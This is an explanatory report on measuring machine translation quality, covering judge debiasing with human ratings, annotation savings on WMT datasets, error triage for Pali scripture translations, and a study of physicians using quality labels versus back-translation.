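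The first version contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Contributors wrote a correct translation and one or more rules for each input, and another speaker of the languages reviewed it. The platform accepted an input only if at least eight of ten automatic translations broke a rule and the human translation broke none.

These rules directly address shared errors, but only those that someone has already found. A translation can pass every rule and still be wrong elsewhere in the sentence. The inputs are also deliberately hard, so a model's pass rate is weak evidence of how well it ordinarily translates. Zouhar and colleagues accept both limits and present the benchmark as a way to find weaknesses.

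### References that began as machine output

A reference is valuable because its author worked out the meaning without help from the systems being tested. WMT's 2026 references only partly meet this condition, because they were made by correcting machine output or selecting from it.

Editors remove only the errors they notice, and even a perfect edit keeps most of the draft's wording. If an editor changes two words out of 20, the draft matches the edited reference on 18 words, while an equally good translation by an unrelated system might match on only 12. Any score that rewards similar wording will favour the system that produced the draft, and probably related systems too.

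Edited references are good for detecting mistakes that an attentive reader would catch, but less reliable for detecting favouritism. Leaving the drafting system and other models in its family out of the comparison removes the most obvious advantage. Automatically selected references are even less independent because no person corrected them, so they can contain any error that the selecting judge misses.

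### Correcting the judge's average with a few ratings

Often the question is simply how good a system's translations are on average. Prediction-powered estimation, the kind of debiasing that Dorner and colleagues studied, combines a judge's scores for all of them with human ratings of a few:

estimate = judge's mean score on all items + mean of (human rating − judge's score) on a random sample

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 translations an average of 88 points. People rate 200 of them, chosen at random, and their ratings average 8 points lower than the judge's scores for the same 200. Subtracting this gap from 88 gives an estimate of 80 for the full set. If the judge overrates every translation by the same amount, the subtraction removes that error, because the error raises the judge's average and the gap equally. If developers calculate the gap separately for each system, they also remove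 any favouritism the judge shows towards particular systems.

The mean of the 200 human ratings would also be right on average. The judge helps because a sample can be unusually easy or hard by chance. We can see this by rearranging the formula and adding a weight w:

estimate = mean human rating + w × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on the sample)

If the judge's scores average 90 on the sample but 88 overall, the sample was probably slightly too easy, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, but the size of its random error depends on the weight.

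Let σ_H and σ_J be the standard deviations of the human ratings and the judge's scores, ρ their correlation and n the number of human ratings. If there are very many unrated items, the judge's overall mean is practically fixed, and the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (σ_H² − 2wρσ_Hσ_J + w²σ_J²) / n

This is smallest when w = ρσ_H/σ_J, which leaves:

variance = σ_H² × (1 − ρ²) / n

With 200 ratings and a standard deviation of 15, the standard error from the ratings alone is 15/√200, or 1.06 points. Adding a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the ratings reduces it to 1.06 × √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.76, and shrinks the 95% margin of error from about 2.1 points to 1.5. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 392 ratings (200/0.51).

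The weight matters more for poor judges. Suppose the judge's scores also have a standard deviation of 15, but their correlation with human ratings is only 0.4. With a weight of 1, the standard error rises to 1.16, which is worse than using no judge at all. With the best weight, 0.4, the standard error is 0.97, slightly better than using no judge.

The number of unrated translations, U, also matters. Accounting for it changes the ρ² in the last formula to ρ² × U/(n + U). With 800 unrated translations and a correlation of 0.7, the 200 ratings are worth about 329 ratings instead of 392.

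### Why the sample must be random and recent

The correction assumes that the average gap between people's scores and the judge's is the same in the sample as in the other translations. This assumption fails if a developer has people rate only the translations with low scores, because low scores are partly due to the judge's error. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 3 points for quality and 4 for the judge's error, translations that score 10 points below average are only 3.6 points worse than average. People would rate them 6.4 points higher than the judge does. This judge is right on average, so adding 6.4 points to its overall mean would make the estimate 6.4 points too high.

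Human ratings collected before a model is optimised against a judge are misleading afterwards, because optimisation can increase the judge's error. Suppose the judge overrates the model's translations by 2 points before training and by 12 points after it. A correction based on the old ratings removes only 2 of the 12 points. People therefore have to rate a random sample of the output that users will receive, after any reranking or training.

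Developers can still sample some groups of texts more heavily than others if they weight each group's average by its share of all the texts. Suppose 20% of a company's texts are hard, but half of the texts it has rated are hard ones. If the hard texts average 75 points and the rest average 90, the overall average is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 90 = 87. A plain average of the ratings would give 82.5.

### How many ratings real judges save

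Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied this method to comparisons between translation systems. They used six datasets from WMT's 2022 to 2024 contests, with 25 to 35 automatic metrics for each. To compare two systems, they replaced each rating in the formula with the difference between the two systems' ratings for the same source, and did the same for the metric's scores. The share of ratings saved is then the squared correlation between the two sets of differences, averaged over all pairs of systems:

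| Dataset | Largest saving with a reference | Largest saving without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 10.1% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 7.0% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 6.9% |

Even with the best metric for each dataset, a comparison that needs 1,000 ratings without a metric would still need between 814 and 907. The correlation of 0.7 in the earlier example was higher than the best averages in these datasets, which were between 0.40 and 0.57 for scores on a single system's translations. Correlations in that range would make 200 ratings as useful as 238 to 296 without a metric. A metric saves fewer ratings when comparing systems, partly because detecting that a source is hard for both doesn't help estimate the difference between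 them.

Newer judges may save more, but we can't tell how much from their contest results. At WMT26, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 on a statistic that also correlates differences between systems. Squaring that score would suggest a saving of 54%. CometKiwi scored 0.600 on the same kind of statistic for English–Chinese in 2023, which would suggest 36%, but it saved only 18.6%. The contest statistic pools all pairs of systems, so a judge's score also depends on how well it identifies which systems are better overall.

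A metric that ranks systems well can still produce small savings. For Japanese–English, the metric XLsim had the highest correlation with people's average scores for whole systems, at 0.987, but ranked 19th of 35 for savings, at 5.6%. Developers who plan to use human ratings anyway should choose a metric by its savings, which they can calculate from a small rated sample.

Having people rate both systems' translations of the same texts often helps more than any of these metrics. In human-only comparisons, using different texts for each system raised the variance by 16% to 181%. In four of the six datasets, using the same texts would save more than a third of the ratings.

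The judge's scores alone gave false confidence. Gao and colleagues used GEMBA scores, without any human ratings, to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between translation systems. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. When they added human ratings, close to 95% did.

When a developer has very few ratings and must also use them to estimate the best weight, the standard test can find false differences too often. In simulations with 20 ratings, it found a difference between two equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, kept this rate close to 5%.

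### Choosing which passages people read

An accurate average does not help someone who reads a seriously wrong passage. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. If 1% of translations contain a dangerous mistake, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 200 includes none of them. Developers therefore often have people read the passages with the worst scores first.

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) tested this on Buddhist scriptures in Pali. Few people can translate Pali well, but a large collection of Pali texts already has an English translation to check the results against. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 passages.

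Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then labelled 3,000 of the translations as valid or as containing a minor or major error. They could consult the published English translation, and the majority decided each label. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the same translations, also with the published translation available. For the triage, the same three models scored the translations from 0 to 100 using GEMBA, without a reference. A second panel of models from the same class as the translating models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok and Kimi K2.6) also gave scores, but no model scored its own translations.

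The table shows how often a randomly chosen translation with a major error got a worse score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 50%:

| Scores from | Major errors according to the models | Major errors according to Metzger |
|---|---|---|
| Three stronger models | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| Models of the translators' class | 88.5% | 78.9% |

The 97.0% figure is partly circular, because the same three models gave both the scores and the labels. If they all misread a Pali term, they may give the translation a high score and then label it valid, though the published translation should have prevented some of these errors. Metzger's labels are the better test, and the scores still agreed well with them, but those labels come from one person, who also designed the study.

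Reading the 10% of translations with the worst scores would catch 81.6% of the major errors labelled by the models, but only 47.3% of those labelled by Metzger. These figures are closer than they look, because Metzger's set contained 91 major errors in 500 translations, so reading 50 translations could catch at most 55%. Of the 50 with the worst scores, 43 contained major errors. Neither 81.6% nor 47.3% applies to the whole collection, because many suspicious translations were deliberately included in both sets. Metzger estimates that only 2.9% of all the translations had major errors.

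The models' labels were also stricter than Metzger's. They matched Metzger's on 85 of the 91 major errors, but the models also marked as faulty 102 of the 310 translations that Metzger considered valid. Such a panel is useful for deciding which translations to read, because it misses few major errors, but it would overestimate how many translations are wrong.

Cheaper signals did worse. One was a measure of how rare and unusual the Pali wording was, which can be calculated before the text is translated. If people read the fifth of the whole collection that ranked highest on this measure, they would catch an estimated 49% of major errors. Including disagreement between the three translations in the ranking raised the estimate to 61%, and translating the English back into Pali added almost nothing further. Once the stronger models' scores were available, giving weight to the rarity measure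 made the ranking worse, because it identifies hard passages rather than bad translations. In a small trial, a reduced version of CometKiwi ranked the translations almost at random.

The gap between the two panels matters most to people who already translate with the best available model. They have no clearly stronger judge, so the lower row of the table is the better guide for them. Even that row may overstate how well a model judges its own translations, because Metzger excluded self-scoring.

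Triage also needs a check on the translations that nobody reads, because without one a developer can't estimate how many errors triage missed. Suppose a developer has 10,000 translations, reads the 1,000 with the worst scores and finds 240 major errors. People then read 300 random translations from the other 9,000 and find three more. That suggests triage missed about 90 major errors and caught roughly 73% of the total. But with only three errors to go on, the number missed could plausibly be between about 20 and 260, so triage could have caught anywhere from about half to nine-tenths of all major errors.

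### Physicians who could not read the translation

Scores help only if people make better decisions with them. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions from Google Translate, and decided whether to give each one to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw a label based on COMET-QE's score, such as "The translation retains most of the meaning of the source", and the other 35 saw Google's translation of the Chinese back into English.

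Three bilingual physicians had established which translations were adequate and how dangerous the errors were. The study's main measure adds a physician's confidence when the decision is right and subtracts it when the decision is wrong. This score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

For dangerous errors, the result was the opposite. The table shows how many physicians in each group correctly withheld four of the bad translations:

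| English source | Risk | With COMET-QE labels | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee. | High | 37% | 91% |
| Instructions to start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 53% | 94% |
| Please try to drink fluids to make sure you are hydrated today. | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| A diagnosis of epilepsy, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |

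Of nine translations with at least a moderate risk, COMET-QE wrongly labeled two as consistent with the source. The translation of the epilepsy instructions was correctly labeled as missing significant parts of the meaning, but a fifth of the physicians who saw that label would still have handed the translation over.

Back-translation let physicians see for themselves when a translation had gone wrong, although it can hide errors that cancel out on the way back. But physicians judged good translations better with the labels. Nearly half the translations in the study were inadequate because Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose difficult sentences. In ordinary use most translations would be adequate, so needless rejections of good translations would matter more.

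The physicians also trusted the less protective tool more. Asked how confident they would be using each tool in their work, they rated the quality labels 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6. They most wanted a yes-or-no verdict, the location of any errors and medically relevant error categories. Newer judges than COMET-QE would probably miss fewer of these errors. Still, a score can improve decisions on average while leaving people exposed to the worst mistakes, so developers should measure both effects.

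### A procedure for checking and rechecking

Suppose a company translates its help pages into 12 languages and wants to publish the best-scoring translations without review. It should first settle what it is deciding and how much error it can tolerate, because these determine how many ratings it needs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the published pages contain a serious error, it needs to check about 150 random pages and find no serious errors. If it is instead choosing between two translation systems, and the differences between their ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, it needs about 440 texts, each rated in both versions, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. A judge that reduces the number of texts needed by 12% would bring that to about 390.

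Before optimising the system, the company should set aside a judge that it will not use for selection, training or adjusting prompts. This judge should differ in type and family from the judges it uses for those purposes. Mechanical checks can run on every page, and any page that fails should go to a person, whatever its score.

People should then rate random samples of the final output, separately for each language and for easy and hard texts. Spreading 200 ratings over 12 languages would leave about 17 for each, with a standard error of 3.6 points, which is too imprecise to set a cut-off for each language. If the company can't collect more ratings, it should start with the languages in which the judge is likely to be weakest and keep reviewing output in those it hasn't tested. The gap between human ratings and the judge's scores in each group shows how far to correct the scores, and a regular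 random sample of the published pages shows which errors still get published.

The company has to repeat some of this work whenever it changes the generator or the judge. If only the judge changes, the old human ratings remain useful because the new judge can score the same translations, but the company should check that the new judge was not trained on those ratings. If the generator changes, people have to rate new translations, because the old ratings describe ones the company no longer produces. A new prompt, a wider search for high-scoring translations or another round of training counts as a change of generator, even if the model keeps its name.
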